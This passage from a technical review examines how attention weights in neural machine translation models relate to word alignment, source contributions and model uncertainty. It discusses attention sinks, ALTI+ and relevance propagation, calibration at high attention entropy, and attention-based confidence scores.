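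The value vectors suggest why. In the model examined most closely, the end-of-sentence token's vector had almost zero length in every head. Of five models trained from different random starts, four had a near-zero vector for the end-of-sentence token in the head that aligned best, and the fifth had one for the full stop. Which token contributes almost nothing seems to be a matter of chance in training.

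In the best layer, links to final tokens made up 60.6% of the alignment errors when the attention weights were assigned to the output word and 38.7% when they were assigned to the input word. Ferrando and Costa-jussà masked these tokens by setting their weights to zero, so that the highest remaining weight determined the link. The alignment error rate (AER) fell from 47.7% to 39.3% for the output word and from 29.8% to 23.5% for the input word, a bigger improvement than norms had given. Also giving more weight to the heads that most affected the output lowered the AER further, to 38.5% and 22.1%.

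So the model often gives some weight to the right source word even when most of the weight is on a final token. But final tokens accounted for three fifths of the errors, and masking them reduced the AER for the output word by less than a fifth. This comparison is rough because AER isn't a simple count of errors, but for many of the words aligned to final tokens, the source word with the next most weight was evidently wrong too.

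Ferrando and Costa-jussà conclude that function words are more likely to have over half their attention on the final tokens, but their counts only partly support this. It was true of 49% of prepositions and other adpositions, 34% of particles and 31% of subordinating conjunctions. Determiners (9%) and auxiliary verbs (5%) are also function words, but both were well below nouns (24%). Some of the nouns are probably cases like "gentlemen" or the later pieces of long words.

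### A weight that turns the source down

With an idle token, a head's attention weights do two jobs at once. Let $g_i$ be the weight on the idle token at step $i$, and suppose its value vector is exactly zero. Dividing the other weights by what is left, $1 - g_i$, gives new weights $\beta_{ij}$ that add up to 1 over the real words. The head's output is then

$$z_i = (1 - g_i)\sum_{j \neq \text{idle}} \beta_{ij}\, v_j$$

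The $\beta_{ij}$ determine which source words the head draws on, and $g_i$ determines how strongly. If the weights are 0.90 on the idle token, 0.08 on "Haus" and 0.02 on "das", the head passes on a mixture of 80% "Haus" and 20% "das" at a tenth of full strength. The residual connection then adds the decoder's own vector, which dominates the sum.

A translation model has good reason to need such a control. Li and Zhu (2017), in *Learning When to Attend for Neural Machine Translation*, counted links in 900 Chinese-English sentence pairs that people had aligned by hand, and 25.3% of the English words had no Chinese counterpart. They built the control into a recurrent model explicitly. Their model can give weight to a "sentinel", a vector computed from the decoder's state, in place of the source:

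$$c_i^{+} = g_i\, s_i + (1 - g_i)\, c_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the sentinel and $c_i$ is the usual context vector. BLEU rose from 35.4 to 36.2, though the new model also had 10 million more parameters. "The" had a sentinel weight of at least 0.9 more often than any other word. "To" and "a" also ranked near the top, and "states" was on the list because it usually followed "united".

A Chinese-English model might be expected to rely on the final tokens when it produces "the", because Chinese has no articles. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's model rarely relied on them for determiners, possibly because German has articles.

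An ordinary Transformer has no sentinel, and softmax forces every head's weights to add up to 1 even when the head has nothing useful to add. The head can then put its attention on a token that contributes little to its output. An *attention sink* is a token that attracts a disproportionate share of attention at many steps. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that sinks are necessary in a simplified case, a single-layer model that should do nothing until a trigger appears. To make its error vanish, such a model must put nearly all its attention on one fixed token whenever the trigger is absent. A model that uses ReLU instead of softmax can solve the same task without a sink, because ReLU doesn't force the weights to add up to 1. According to a survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), researchers have confirmed that sink tokens have small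 value vectors in several language and vision models, but how training makes them small is still unclear.

### What attention to final tokens explains

The full title of Ferrando and Costa-jussà's paper adds that attention weights "largely explain model predictions". Given the value vectors, the weights can explain how much a layer adds from the source at a given step. A large weight on a token with a small value vector means that the layer adds little. An alignment score counts such a weight as an error, even though it is information about the model.

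The weight on the final tokens also doesn't explain the prediction. It doesn't show which earlier word led to "gentlemen", and Ferrando and Costa-jussà needed saliency scores to find that it was "ladies". It also doesn't show why the model preferred "gentlemen" to another word that could follow "ladies and".

A model may also use the source heavily even when one layer takes little input from it, because the residual entering the fifth layer already contains source information from the first four. A model could get "gentlemen" from "Kollegen" in the second layer and take nothing from the source in the fifth, and the fifth layer's weights would look the same as if the word had come from the prefix alone.

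Their perturbation measure avoids this problem because it tests the whole model, but it has other limits. Adding 1% noise shows only how the model responds to small changes, and a word's probability may barely change with noise on either side if it is already near 1. The paper compares the measure with attention mainly on one example. Its counts over the whole test set cover attention and alignment errors but not the measured contributions. The results come from one language pair and a small model, and they left other languages and multilingual models to later work.

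### Source and prefix shares through the whole network

*Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) splits each prediction into a source share and a prefix share that add up to 1. The method, layerwise relevance propagation, starts from the score of the model's highest-scoring word and works backward through the network. Each unit passes its relevance to its inputs in proportion to how much they increased its value. If two inputs added 3 and 1 to a unit and a third subtracted 2, they would get 75%, 25% and none of its relevance. The method then adds up the relevance that reached the source tokens and, separately, the prefix tokens.

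Voita and colleagues ignored negative contributions after a version that included them gave heatmaps that did not look reasonable. This choice is debatable because looking reasonable is a test of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

They applied the method to English-French Transformers and found that the source share falls as the translation gets longer, with a large drop at the end-of-sentence token. Models trained on more data, up to 30 million sentence pairs, generally relied more on the source. When they replaced the prefix with the beginning of an unrelated sentence, the source share dropped sharply, even if the false prefix was only one token long.

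Replacing 10% of the target words with random ones during training raised the source's share of the contribution, presumably because the model learned to rely less on the target prefix. *Non-Fluent Synthetic Target-Language Data Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2024) reports a similar effect from adding altered target sentences to the training data, using a normalized version of the type of measure used by Ferrando and Costa-jussà.

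Voita and colleagues found that the source end-of-sentence token influenced translations much more than any other source token, which seems to contradict the idea that it is idle. They suggest that it may help the model track the distance to the end of the sentence.

But a token with a zero value vector can still have a large effect on the calculation, even if it carries no information about the sentence. If it takes 0.9 of the weight, it cuts the contribution of every other source word to a tenth. Relevance propagation follows the calculation of the weights as well as the value vectors, so it can detect this effect. The token may also affect other positions inside the encoder. Voita and colleagues also rescaled the source contributions to the same total at every step before adding them up, so steps where the source hardly mattered counted as much as the others.

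ALTI+, the method Ferrando and colleagues introduced in 2022, takes a different route. It writes the output of each attention block as a sum of parts, one for each input, and gives a part a larger share the closer it is to the whole:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\left(0,\ \lVert \tilde{y}_i \rVert_1 - \lVert \tilde{y}_i - t_{ij} \rVert_1\right)}{\sum_k \max\left(0,\ \lVert \tilde{y}_i \rVert_1 - \lVert \tilde{y}_i - t_{ik} \rVert_1\right)}$$

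Here $\tilde{y}_i$ is the block's output, $t_{ij}$ is the part from input $j$, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_1$ is the sum of a vector's absolute values. Suppose the output is (4, 2), the sum of (0, 0) from the end-of-sentence token, (1, 1.5) from the encoder state at "Haus" and (3, 0.5) from the residual. Their distances from the output are 6, 3.5 and 2.5, so their shares are 0, 0.42 and 0.58. The end-of-sentence token's share would be 0 even if its attention weight were 0.9.

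ALTI+ then multiplies the shares along each path through the network and adds up the products. In the German-English model, on average, only 41% of an encoder state came from the word at its own position. With that figure, the path from "Haus" through its own encoder state would contribute 0.42 × 0.41 = 0.17. ALTI+ traces the residual's 0.58 back through the lower layers in the same way, so it also counts source information that entered earlier.

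For the output word, the shares in the fifth layer gave an AER of 38.8%, about the same as attention weights gave with the final tokens masked. Attention to the end-of-sentence token also correlated strongly with the residual's share in almost every layer. This correlation supports the account of idle attention, but it is not independent evidence that the prefix determined the prediction, because if the token's value vector is near zero, more weight on it almost necessarily increases the residual's share.

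Ferrando and colleagues also applied ALTI+ to M2M, a translation model for 100 languages. The source share was much lower when M2M translated from English into Zulu or Xhosa than in the opposite direction. These two languages have little training data, and the researchers suggest that the model makes less use of the source when its own output is in such a language. A low source share, like heavy attention to the end-of-sentence token, can be a warning sign of hallucination.

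A high source share doesn't mean that a translation is right. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which introduced the 200-language model NLLB-200, used ALTI+ to investigate offensive words in translations. The source share was 0.35 for "idiots" in a translation from Wolof, where the prefix contributed more, and 0.77 for an accurate translation of "Nazis". For one mistranslated word it was 0.68, nearly as high as for the accurate one. *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022) treats a share below 40% as a sign that the word is much more likely to be a hallucination. The calculation also leaves out the final softmax, so the shares describe what contributed to the decoder's last vector, not why the model chose one word over another.

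In a large language model, other parts of the prompt can also contribute more than the source sentence. Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024), in *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, applied ALTI, the encoder-style version of the method, to Llama-2 and to Tower, which is Llama-2 trained further on translation. Each prompt contained five example translations. Earlier examples generally contributed more than later ones, and the first contributed the most in over 95% of cases for models without training on parallel text. An instruction placed before the examples contributed very little, so position wasn't the only factor. In one failure, Tower copied the first example's translation, and the sentence it was supposed to translate contributed only about a quarter as much as that example's source sentence.

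### Idle attention in NLLB-200

Mutisya and Mugane (2026), in *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, measured where attention goes in the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200. They averaged over all layers, heads and steps for 1,000 English sentences translated into each of four African languages:

| Target language | Special tokens, mainly end-of-sentence | Punctuation | Language tags | All other tokens |
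|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 78.1% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 16.5% |
| Somali | 82.3% | 2.7% | 1.7% | 13.3% |
| Kikuyu | 86.6% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 9.4% |
| Luo | 85.7% | 3.1% | 2.0% | 9.2% |

When 200 English sentences were translated into German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi, the other tokens received 17 to 20% of the attention. Heavy attention to the end of the sentence is therefore not limited to one small German-English model.

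Mutisya and Mugane recommend removing the special tokens, tags and punctuation and rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1. This is sensible before extracting word links, and it resembles the masking that lowered the AER in German-English. But it discards $g_i$, the part of the weights that could show how much the model uses the source. It also gives every step and head the same importance. Weights of 0.006 and 0.004 on two words become 0.6 and 0.4, the same as if the head had put no weight on the end-of-sentence token.

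Their evidence that filtering reveals better information is weak. The score they call similarity rose from 36.7% to 70.7%, but it measures how close the average weights are to being equal, and removing a dominant peak tends to raise it whether or not the remaining weights are meaningful. They checked the links only by inspection. They also draw conclusions about language families from entropies of 6.5 to 6.9 bits. An entropy of 6.5 bits requires at least 91 positions, but their source sentences averaged 22 tokens, so these can't be the entropies of single output steps.

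They also didn't measure the value vectors, so the percentages don't settle whether the end-of-sentence token in NLLB-200 contributes little or holds a summary of the sentence. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found both kinds of sink in the same vision Transformers. Some had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, while others had vectors of normal length and added the same information at many positions.

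They also proved that a strong sink can be idle only if its vector is short. If a head gives a token at least $1 - \epsilon$ of the weight, its output is no longer than $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V$, then the token's vector satisfies

$$\lVert v \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V}{1 - \epsilon}$$

If a token has a weight of 0.9, the output is no longer than 0.05, and no vector is longer than 2, the token's vector can't be longer than 0.28.

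Fesser and colleagues then changed the sinks and measured the effect on the final layer. Setting an idle sink's value vector to zero made little difference, but giving it an ordinary vector or removing the attention to it was disruptive. Removing the contribution of the other kind of sink changed the result. Tests like these would show which kind NLLB-200 has. The idle kind seems more likely, since Ferrando and colleagues found similar patterns of value-vector lengths in M2M and in their German-English model.

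## Whether spread-out attention means the model is uncertain

Idle tokens distort attention entropy as well as word links. A head that gives 0.90 of its weight to an idle end-of-sentence token, 0.08 to "Haus" and 0.02 to "das" has an entropy of only 0.38, which looks decisive even though most of the weight does nothing. Researchers can filter such tokens out. It is harder to show that the remaining spread has anything to do with doubt. The argument that it does has several steps:

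1. An attention weight is the probability that the next target word translates a given source word.
2. If the weights are diffuse, the model is therefore undecided about which source word to translate.
3. This indecision makes the model unsure of the next target word.
4. The words a model is unsure of are more often wrong.
5. So diffuse attention is a sign of a likely mistake.

Attention entropy could correlate with mistakes even if some of these steps are false. For example, rare words might cause both high attention entropy and mistakes. But then the correlation would hold only where that common cause is present, and it would be wrong to call attention entropy the model's uncertainty.

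### What a model can be unsure about

A sentence often has more than one good translation. Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, found the sentence "The President cut off the speaker" almost 800 times in their English-French training data, with 36 different French translations. A good model should spread its probability over several words here, any of which would be correct.

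The source sentence can also leave out information that the target language requires. To translate "the doctor" into German, a model has to choose between the masculine "Arzt" and the feminine "Ärztin". It could put all its attention on "doctor" and still give each German word a probability of 0.5, so a model can be uncertain about its output even when its attention is concentrated on one word.

Ott and colleagues regard both as uncertainty inherent in the task, and contrast them with noise in the training data. In 1.1 to 2.0% of the training pairs they examined, the "translation" was mostly a copy of the source sentence. Their English-French model learned to copy source sentences too. It gave a low probability to copying the first source word, but after about three copied words it was almost certain to copy the next one. The result is a useless translation with very low output entropy.

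A model may also lack knowledge, for instance because a word was rare in training. *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (2021) divides output entropy into a part from words that suit the input and a part from words that don't:

$$H^{\text{out}}_i = -\sum_{w \,\in\, \text{suitable}} p_i(w) \ln p_i(w) \;-\sum_{w \,\in\, \text{unsuitable}} p_i(w) \ln p_i(w)$$

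The model gives probability to unsuitable words because the context confuses it or it has had too little training. Probabilities of 0.5 for "begin" and 0.5 for "start" give an output entropy of 0.69. Probabilities of 0.5 for "begin" and 0.5 for "snake" give the same entropy, though only the probability on "snake" suggests one of these problems. If the model gives "snake" a probability of 1, the output entropy is 0 even though the word is wrong.

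A word the model is uncertain about is therefore likely to be a mistake only when the uncertainty comes from noise or missing knowledge. Ott and colleagues drew 10,000 random translations per sentence from their English-French model, and these covered only 24.9% of the model's total probability. Yet professional translators preferred the model's translation to the human reference 46.4% of the time, and the reference 42.0% of the time. Coverage can be low even when the model is fairly certain of each word, because word probabilities multiply. If each of 25 words has a probability of 0.9, the whole sentence has a probability of only 0.07.

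Not all of the spread came from legitimate alternatives, though. The model's translations varied more than human ones. Two human translations of the same sentence had an average BLEU overlap of 44.5, compared with 28.6 for two translations sampled at random from the model.

### Diffuse weights without indecision

Standard attention takes a weighted average of the encoder states, and the model makes one prediction from that average, so it never has to select a single alignment. Several positions may share the weight because the prediction depends on all of them.

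In an early example, a heatmap from Bahdanau and colleagues shows the model translating "the man" as "l'homme" and attending to both "the" and "man" when it writes "l'". French has four forms of "the" ("le", "la", "les" and "l'"), and the noun determines which one is right. A conventional alignment links "l'" only to "the", which isn't enough to choose the form.

Suppose a model with all its attention on "the" would give "le", "la", "les" and "l'" probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.15. With its attention split equally between "the" and "man", it gives "l'" 0.97 and the other forms 0.01 each. Spreading its attention makes the model more certain, as the output entropy falls from 1.30 to 0.17 while the attention entropy rises from 0 to 0.69.

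The heatmap offers a reason for diffuse attention that is unrelated to uncertainty. It doesn't prove that the model needed to attend to "man", though, because the encoder state at "the" may already contain information about the noun.

Attention can also be spread out because a word is split into subwords. A model may split a name such as "Burtone" into three pieces. If it gives each piece a third of its attention while copying the name, the attention entropy is $\ln 3 = 1.10$, although there is no doubt about which word to translate. Adding up the weights of the pieces before calculating the entropy reduces it to 0.

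The effect of sentence length on entropy is harder to correct. Suppose a head gives half its weight to the right source word and shares the other half equally among all the others. Its entropy is 1.79 in a 10-token sentence and 2.52 in a 40-token one. Researchers often correct for length by dividing the entropy by its maximum possible value, which gives 0.78 and 0.68. The head then looks more focused in the longer sentence, even though the right word has the same weight in both.

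In a latent-alignment model, which averages predictions instead of vectors, the weights do mean what the uncertainty reading assumes. Deng and colleagues trained several German-English models with the same architecture and compared their attention entropies. In the table, a model with lower perplexity gives the reference translations more probability.

| Model | Attention entropy | Perplexity | BLEU |
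|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 1.24 | 7.17 | 32.8 |
| Latent alignment, exact sum | 0.82 | 6.34 | 33.3 |
| Latent alignment, variational | 0.54 | 6.08 | 33.7 |
| Hard attention | 0.05 | 7.37 | 31.4 |

During training, the variational model used a second network that estimated the alignment with access to the whole translation. Hard attention trains the model on the average log probability over positions. This heavily penalizes weight on any position that would predict the wrong word, so the weights collapse onto one position.

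When the model had to use its attention weights as probabilities of alternative alignments, their entropy was a third lower than with standard attention, and the predictions were better. This suggests that much of the spread in standard attention does not reflect uncertainty between alignments. The hard-attention model had almost no attention entropy but the worst translations in the table, so comparing attention entropy across models does not reliably show which one translates better.

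There is also some evidence that attention weights behave like alignment probabilities. Deng and colleagues took a model trained with standard attention and, at test time, made a separate prediction from each of its five most attended positions, then averaged the predictions. Performance dropped only slightly, and they think this may mean that standard attention approximates latent alignment. But training with latent alignment and testing with standard attention worked badly.

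Shankar, Garg and Sarawagi (2018), in *Surprisingly Easy Hard-Attention for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, trained models to average predictions from the six most attended positions. With a typical search setting, BLEU was 0.8 to 1.7 higher than with standard attention on five translation tasks. Using only the most attended position at test time lowered BLEU only slightly. From German to English, for example, it fell from 29.0 to 28.4, still above the 27.7 of standard attention. In these models, the top position was usually enough even when several positions had weight.

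Even true alignment probabilities can be spread out when the model is confident about how to translate each word. Before generating either "since" or "exports", a model may give similar probabilities to translating either source word next, but a high probability to one translation of each. In one example, Deng and colleagues' second network corrected the alignments of "actually" and "violent" because it had access to the next word. *Posterior Attention Models for Sequence to Sequence Learning* builds this correction into the model, which updates its attention distribution after each word to take account of that word and passes the updated distribution to the next step.

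The best reason to connect diffuse attention with missing knowledge comes from how models learn. In *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) describe two stages of training. At first the weights are nearly uniform, and the model learns which target words tend to occur with which source words. Once it has learned that "Haus" translates as "house", it learns to attend to "Haus" when the correct output is "house". On this account, attention stays diffuse for words whose translations the model hasn't yet learned, so a trained model might still have diffuse attention for very rare words. But the account describes training, and a trained model can also have diffuse attention for the reasons above.

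### How averaging can hide doubt

Sometimes two source positions do point to different words. Even then, their disagreement may not reach the output.

Suppose one encoder state favors a target word with log-odds of +6, and another opposes it with log-odds of −2. Log-odds are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so on their own the two states would give the word probabilities of 0.998 and 0.119. Each state gets an attention weight of 0.5. If the output layer is linear, the model averages the log-odds:

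$$\frac{6 + (-2)}{2} = 2, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2}} = 0.88$$

A latent-alignment model with the same weights averages the probabilities:

$$p = \frac{0.998 + 0.119}{2} = 0.56$$

The attention entropy is 0.69 in both models. If there is only one alternative word, the output entropy is also 0.69 in the latent-alignment model, but only 0.37 with standard attention. Someone who saw only the probability of 0.88 would miss most of the disagreement between the two positions.

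With two possible words and equal weights, averaging the log-odds gives an answer at least as confident as averaging the probabilities. With unequal weights, it can be less confident. For example, suppose one state has log-odds of +10 and a weight of 0.1, and another has log-odds of −2 and a weight of 0.9. Standard attention, which averages the log-odds, gives the word a probability of 0.31. The latent-alignment model, which averages the probabilities, gives it 0.21, which is further from an even split. So averaging the log-odds doesn't always produce overconfidence, but it does mean that the output's uncertainty no longer reliably reflects how much the positions disagree.

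Whether 0.88 is too confident depends on why the attention is spread out, which can't be determined from the attention weights alone. If the two states provide separate evidence about the same word, as "the" and "man" do for "l'", it makes sense to let strong evidence outweigh weak evidence. If they are competing candidates for what to translate next, 0.56 is the better answer.

### Calibration at high attention entropy

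Kumar and Sarawagi (2019), in *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation*, argue that real models lose the uncertainty in their attention weights because attention averages it out, after which the weights no longer influence the output. That claim is too strong, because the weights determine the blend of states passed to the later layers, and those layers are not linear. A decoder could learn to detect a blend of conflicting states and respond with a flatter distribution, although the design does not guarantee this.

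If it does not, the model should be less well calibrated when its attention is diffuse. To measure calibration, Kumar and Sarawagi sorted predictions into bins by their probability and compared the average probability in each bin with how often the predictions were right. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it gives a probability of about 0.9, the gap is 0.3. Their calibration error covers every word in the vocabulary, not just the top choice:

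$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{b}\left|\;\sum_{i,\,w\,:\;p_i(w)\,\in\, I_b} p_i(w)\,\bigl(\delta_i(w) - p_i(w)\bigr)\right|$$

Here $L$ is the number of output steps, $I_b$ is the range of probabilities in bin $b$, and $\delta_i(w)$ is 1 if $w$ is the correct word at step $i$ and 0 otherwise.

Five recurrent models and a Transformer were all miscalibrated, even though they were always given the correct target prefix. Their calibration errors ranged from 2.9% to 9.8%, and the five recurrent models were overconfident. In the bin of its most confident predictions, the English-Vietnamese model had an average probability of 0.98 but was right only 82% of the time.

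They then split the steps of the recurrent models by attention entropy. GNMT is a recurrent design from Google.

| Model | Calibration error, attention entropy below 1.0 | Calibration error, attention entropy of 1.0 or more |
|---|---|---|
| English-Vietnamese | 9.0% | 13.0% |
| English-German GNMT, 4 layers | 4.5% | 5.3% |
| English-German GNMT, 8 layers | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| German-English, standard | 2.3% | 4.1% |
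| German-English GNMT | 3.8% | 2.3% |
| German-English GNMT, only predictions with a probability of 0.8 to 1.0 | 3.9% | 5.9% |

Kumar and Sarawagi left out the Transformer because it has several attention heads and no obvious single entropy. In four of the five recurrent models, calibration error was higher when attention was diffuse. In the fifth, German-English GNMT, this pattern appeared only among confident predictions. They don't report that breakdown for any other model, so this result is weaker evidence than the results for the other four.

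The two English-German differences are also small, and the end-of-sentence token could account for part of them if attention tends to be diffuse at the end of a sentence. That token was by far the worst calibrated. When the four-layer English-German model gave it a probability between 0.90 and 0.95, that prediction was correct only 60% of the time. The threshold of 1.0 is also low enough that attention split equally among three pieces of a name counts as high entropy.

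Taken at face value, the results support attention entropy as a clue to errors but count against the idea that diffuse attention makes the model uncertain. If diffuse attention lowered the model's output probabilities to match its accuracy at those steps, the calibration error would not rise. It does rise, so the probabilities don't fully reflect the difficulty. The table doesn't show the direction of the error, but these models are overconfident overall, so their probabilities are probably too high when attention is diffuse.

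This could make attention entropy more useful for spotting errors, because it could add information that the output probabilities lack. It also means that "model uncertainty" is a misleading name for attention entropy, since that uncertainty doesn't appear in the model's predictions.

Kumar and Sarawagi used attention entropy to correct the probabilities. Their method builds on temperature scaling, which divides a model's scores by a number $T$. With $T = 2$, the log-odds of 2 in the example above become 1, and the probability falls from 0.88 to 0.73. Ordinary temperature scaling uses the same $T$ everywhere, but their $T$ changes with the attention entropy and with the log probability of each word.

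They first correct the end-of-sentence token, using the share $c_i$ of source tokens that have received a total attention of more than 0.35 so far:

$$l'_i(w) = \ln p_i(w) + [\,w = \text{end}\,]\;\ln \sigma\bigl(a\,(c_i - b)\bigr)$$

The bracket is 1 for the end-of-sentence token and 0 for every other word, $\sigma$ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability, and $a$ and $b$ are learned. This makes it less likely that the model will stop while much of the source is still uncovered. The temperature is then

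$$\frac{1}{T_i(w)} = g\bigl(H^{\text{att}}_i\bigr)\; h\bigl(l'_i(w)\bigr)$$

where $g$ and $h$ are tiny neural networks. Kumar and Sarawagi trained all of these parts on 2,000 examples without changing the translation model.

The correction lowered every model's calibration error, for example from 9.8% to 3.5% for English-Vietnamese. BLEU rose by up to 0.4, although it fell by 0.1 for one model. Rescaling can change a translation because the search for the best sentence multiplies the probabilities of successive words, so a small change to one word's probability can change which sentence scores highest.

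This is only weak evidence for the value of attention entropy. A single fixed temperature reduced the calibration error of the recurrent models almost as well, to 3.8% for English-Vietnamese, and did slightly better for one of the English-German models. The fixed temperature didn't improve BLEU for most of these models, so the more detailed correction had some advantage. But that correction also used source coverage and word probabilities, so the comparison doesn't isolate what attention entropy contributed.

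Poor calibration isn't universal either. Ott and colleagues found their convolutional model well calibrated for single words, and Kumar and Sarawagi confirmed this in a quick check of a similar model. But in *On the Inference Calibration of Neural Machine Translation*, Wang, Tu and colleagues found that models with good calibration on reference translations were still badly miscalibrated when they produced their own, as they do in real use. Attention entropy could also relate differently to calibration when models produce their own translations.

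### Attention entropy and output entropy in other tasks

Comparing attention entropy with output entropy at each step tests more directly whether diffuse attention makes a model unsure. Xu, Desai and Durrett (2020) did this in *Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty* for PEGASUS and BART, two Transformers that summarize news articles and, like translation models, have cross-attention. They added up the weights from all heads and layers and discarded the 5% of source tokens that most often received substantial attention, which should remove many idle tokens.

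They grouped the output steps by output entropy and averaged the attention entropy in each group. Attention entropy was especially low where output entropy was below 0.5, and it rose with output entropy up to about 1.5. Above that, it leveled off in three of the four combinations of model and dataset. So attention entropy helped to separate steps with low uncertainty from those with high uncertainty, but it mostly did not separate high uncertainty from very high uncertainty. Because the results are group averages, they don't show how well the two entropies match at individual steps.

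Copying explains much of the relationship between attention entropy and output entropy. The models were usually confident when they copied a phrase from the article, and at confident steps they put a lot of attention on the places in the article where the word just written and the next word appear. After "New" in a passage about "New York", both the right place to attend to and the next word are obvious. Xu and colleagues doubt that low attention entropy causes low output entropy. A translation model copies names and numbers but not much else, so the relationship may be weaker in translation.

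A newer study of self-attention, *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), found a weak relationship in the opposite direction. It compared the two entropies over 97,995 tokens that language models wrote while solving math problems, averaging the heads in one middle layer and dividing the attention entropy by its maximum. The correlation was −0.19, so more diffuse attention went with slightly less uncertainty about the next token, and one entropy accounted for only about 4% of the variation in the other.

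They also used the entropies to choose which tokens to train on. When they trained a Qwen3 model only on the fifth of tokens with the most diffuse attention, five of eight runs collapsed. A model trained only on tokens with high output entropy averaged 34.4 across four math benchmarks, the same as one trained on all tokens. Evidently, the tokens with high attention entropy are not the same ones that have high output entropy. A routine step in a proof can draw on many earlier statements, while an uncertain one may depend on just two. The exact correlation may not carry over to translation, because the model was doing math reasoning and its attention covered the whole prompt and response.

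The weak correlation that Ghader and Monz found for verbs is less direct evidence because it is with prediction loss, not output entropy. Spread-out attention sometimes accompanies uncertain output, but the relationship varies with the task, the model and the type of word.

### Words with more than one meaning

Ambiguous nouns are a useful test case because they are a specific source of uncertainty for a model. Tang and colleagues expected models to attend less to ambiguous nouns than to other nouns, but their recurrent model did not.

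Their Transformer was even further from the prediction, with average weights of 0.74 on ambiguous nouns and 0.69 on all nouns. They took the highest weight from the eight heads in each layer and averaged these over the layers, which makes the Transformer's weights look higher than the recurrent model's. But this applies equally to both groups of nouns, and ambiguous nouns had the higher average in every layer.

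The attention weight on the noun increased until the fifth of the eight layers and dropped sharply in the last one. In the sentence where "Stelle" means a job, the last layer also attended to "garantiert" ("guaranteed") and "Leuten" ("people") when the model wrote "job". Tang and colleagues conclude that the lower layers find the right source word and the upper layers gather context from related words.

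If they are right, diffuse attention in the upper layers is a normal part of translating a noun. After a manual check, the Transformer had chosen the right meaning for 86% of the ambiguous nouns and the recurrent model for 80%, so this use of context did not coincide with worse choices. The average drop in the last layer is weaker evidence than the "Stelle" example, because some of the weight may have moved to idle tokens instead of context words.

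Models didn't reliably spread their attention when they had seen few examples of a meaning, either. Over 80% of the wrong choices in both models involved a meaning that appeared fewer than 2,000 times in the training data. Tang and colleagues note that a model may still choose the wrong meaning when a noun is used in a rare sense, even if it attends strongly to that noun. Very low attention to the noun was therefore a sign of a likely error, but high attention did not mean that the model would translate it correctly.

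Tang, Sennrich and Nivre (2019), in *Encoders Help You Disambiguate Word Senses in Neural Machine Translation*, tested their earlier conclusion that the encoder supplies the context needed to separate the meanings. They trained a small classifier. The classifier received a vector for an ambiguous noun and the embedding of a possible translation, and had to decide whether the translation was right in that sentence. The vector came from one of three places in the translation model:

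| Source of the vector | German-English, recurrent | German-English, Transformer | German-French, recurrent | German-French, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embedding, without context | 63.1% | 63.2% | 68.7% | 68.9% |
| Top encoder layer | 94.2% | 97.2% | 91.7% | 95.6% |
| Top decoder layer | 97.5% | 98.3% | 95.1% | 96.9% |

A word embedding is the same in every sentence, so a classifier that uses it can at best learn the word's most common meaning. The encoder states raised accuracy by 23 to 34 points, and most of that gain was already present in the first layer. The decoder added only one to three points. A classifier may find information that the translation model ignores, but these results strongly suggest that the model separates the meanings mostly in the encoder.

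The encoder uses context to interpret ambiguous words before the decoder computes cross-attention weights, so the weights can't show this process. If a sentence gives no clue to whether the German word "Stelle" means "place" or "job", the encoder state at that position may leave both meanings open. The decoder could then put all its attention on "Stelle" and still give the two English words similar probabilities.

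Tang and colleagues also measured self-attention in the Transformer encoder, averaged over heads. Attention from ambiguous nouns put less weight on the noun itself than attention from other nouns did, so here the model did draw more on context. From the second layer on, attention from ambiguous nouns also had lower entropy than attention from nouns in general, because the encoder concentrated on a few relevant words. If spread-out attention meant uncertainty, it should have been more diffuse for ambiguous nouns.

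## Attention entropy as a predictor of translation quality

Diffuse attention could help people find bad translations even if it doesn't show that a model is unsure. This depends on whether translations with more diffuse attention get lower human ratings, and whether attention helps predict those ratings better than the model's output probabilities do alone. Kumar and Sarawagi found that calibration is often worse when attention entropy is high, which gives some reason to expect that attention would improve the predictions.

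### A confidence score built from attention weights

In *Confidence through Attention*, Rikters and Fishel (2017) proposed a score for recurrent models that needs only the attention weights, without training or a reference translation. They expected weak or scattered connections between source and target to go with low confidence.

One part of the score, the coverage deviation penalty, adds up the attention that each source token receives over the whole translation. It penalizes totals far from 1:

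$$\text{CDP} = -\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\ln\!\left(1 + \Bigl(1 - \sum_{i=1}^{I}\alpha_{ij}\Bigr)^{2}\right)$$

Here $J$ is the number of source tokens and $I$ the number of target tokens. A source token whose attention weights total 1 gets no penalty, while a total of 0.2 gets a penalty of 0.49 and a total of 2.5 gets 1.18. If the total is very low, the model may have skipped the token, and if it is high, the model may have translated the token several times. But the German "Apfelbaum" correctly becomes two English words, "apple tree", so its total should be near 2, which gets a penalty of 0.69. Rikters and Fishel left a correction for such words to later work.

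The other part, the "absentmindedness penalty", is the average attention entropy with its sign reversed:

$$\text{AP}_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\alpha_{ij}\ln\alpha_{ij}$$

(The paper prints a minus sign in front, but all its reported values are negative, so the sign here matches them.) A corresponding penalty, $\text{AP}_{\text{in}}$, measures how widely each source token's attention spreads over the target tokens. The confidence score is the sum of the three penalties, and a score closer to zero means more confidence.

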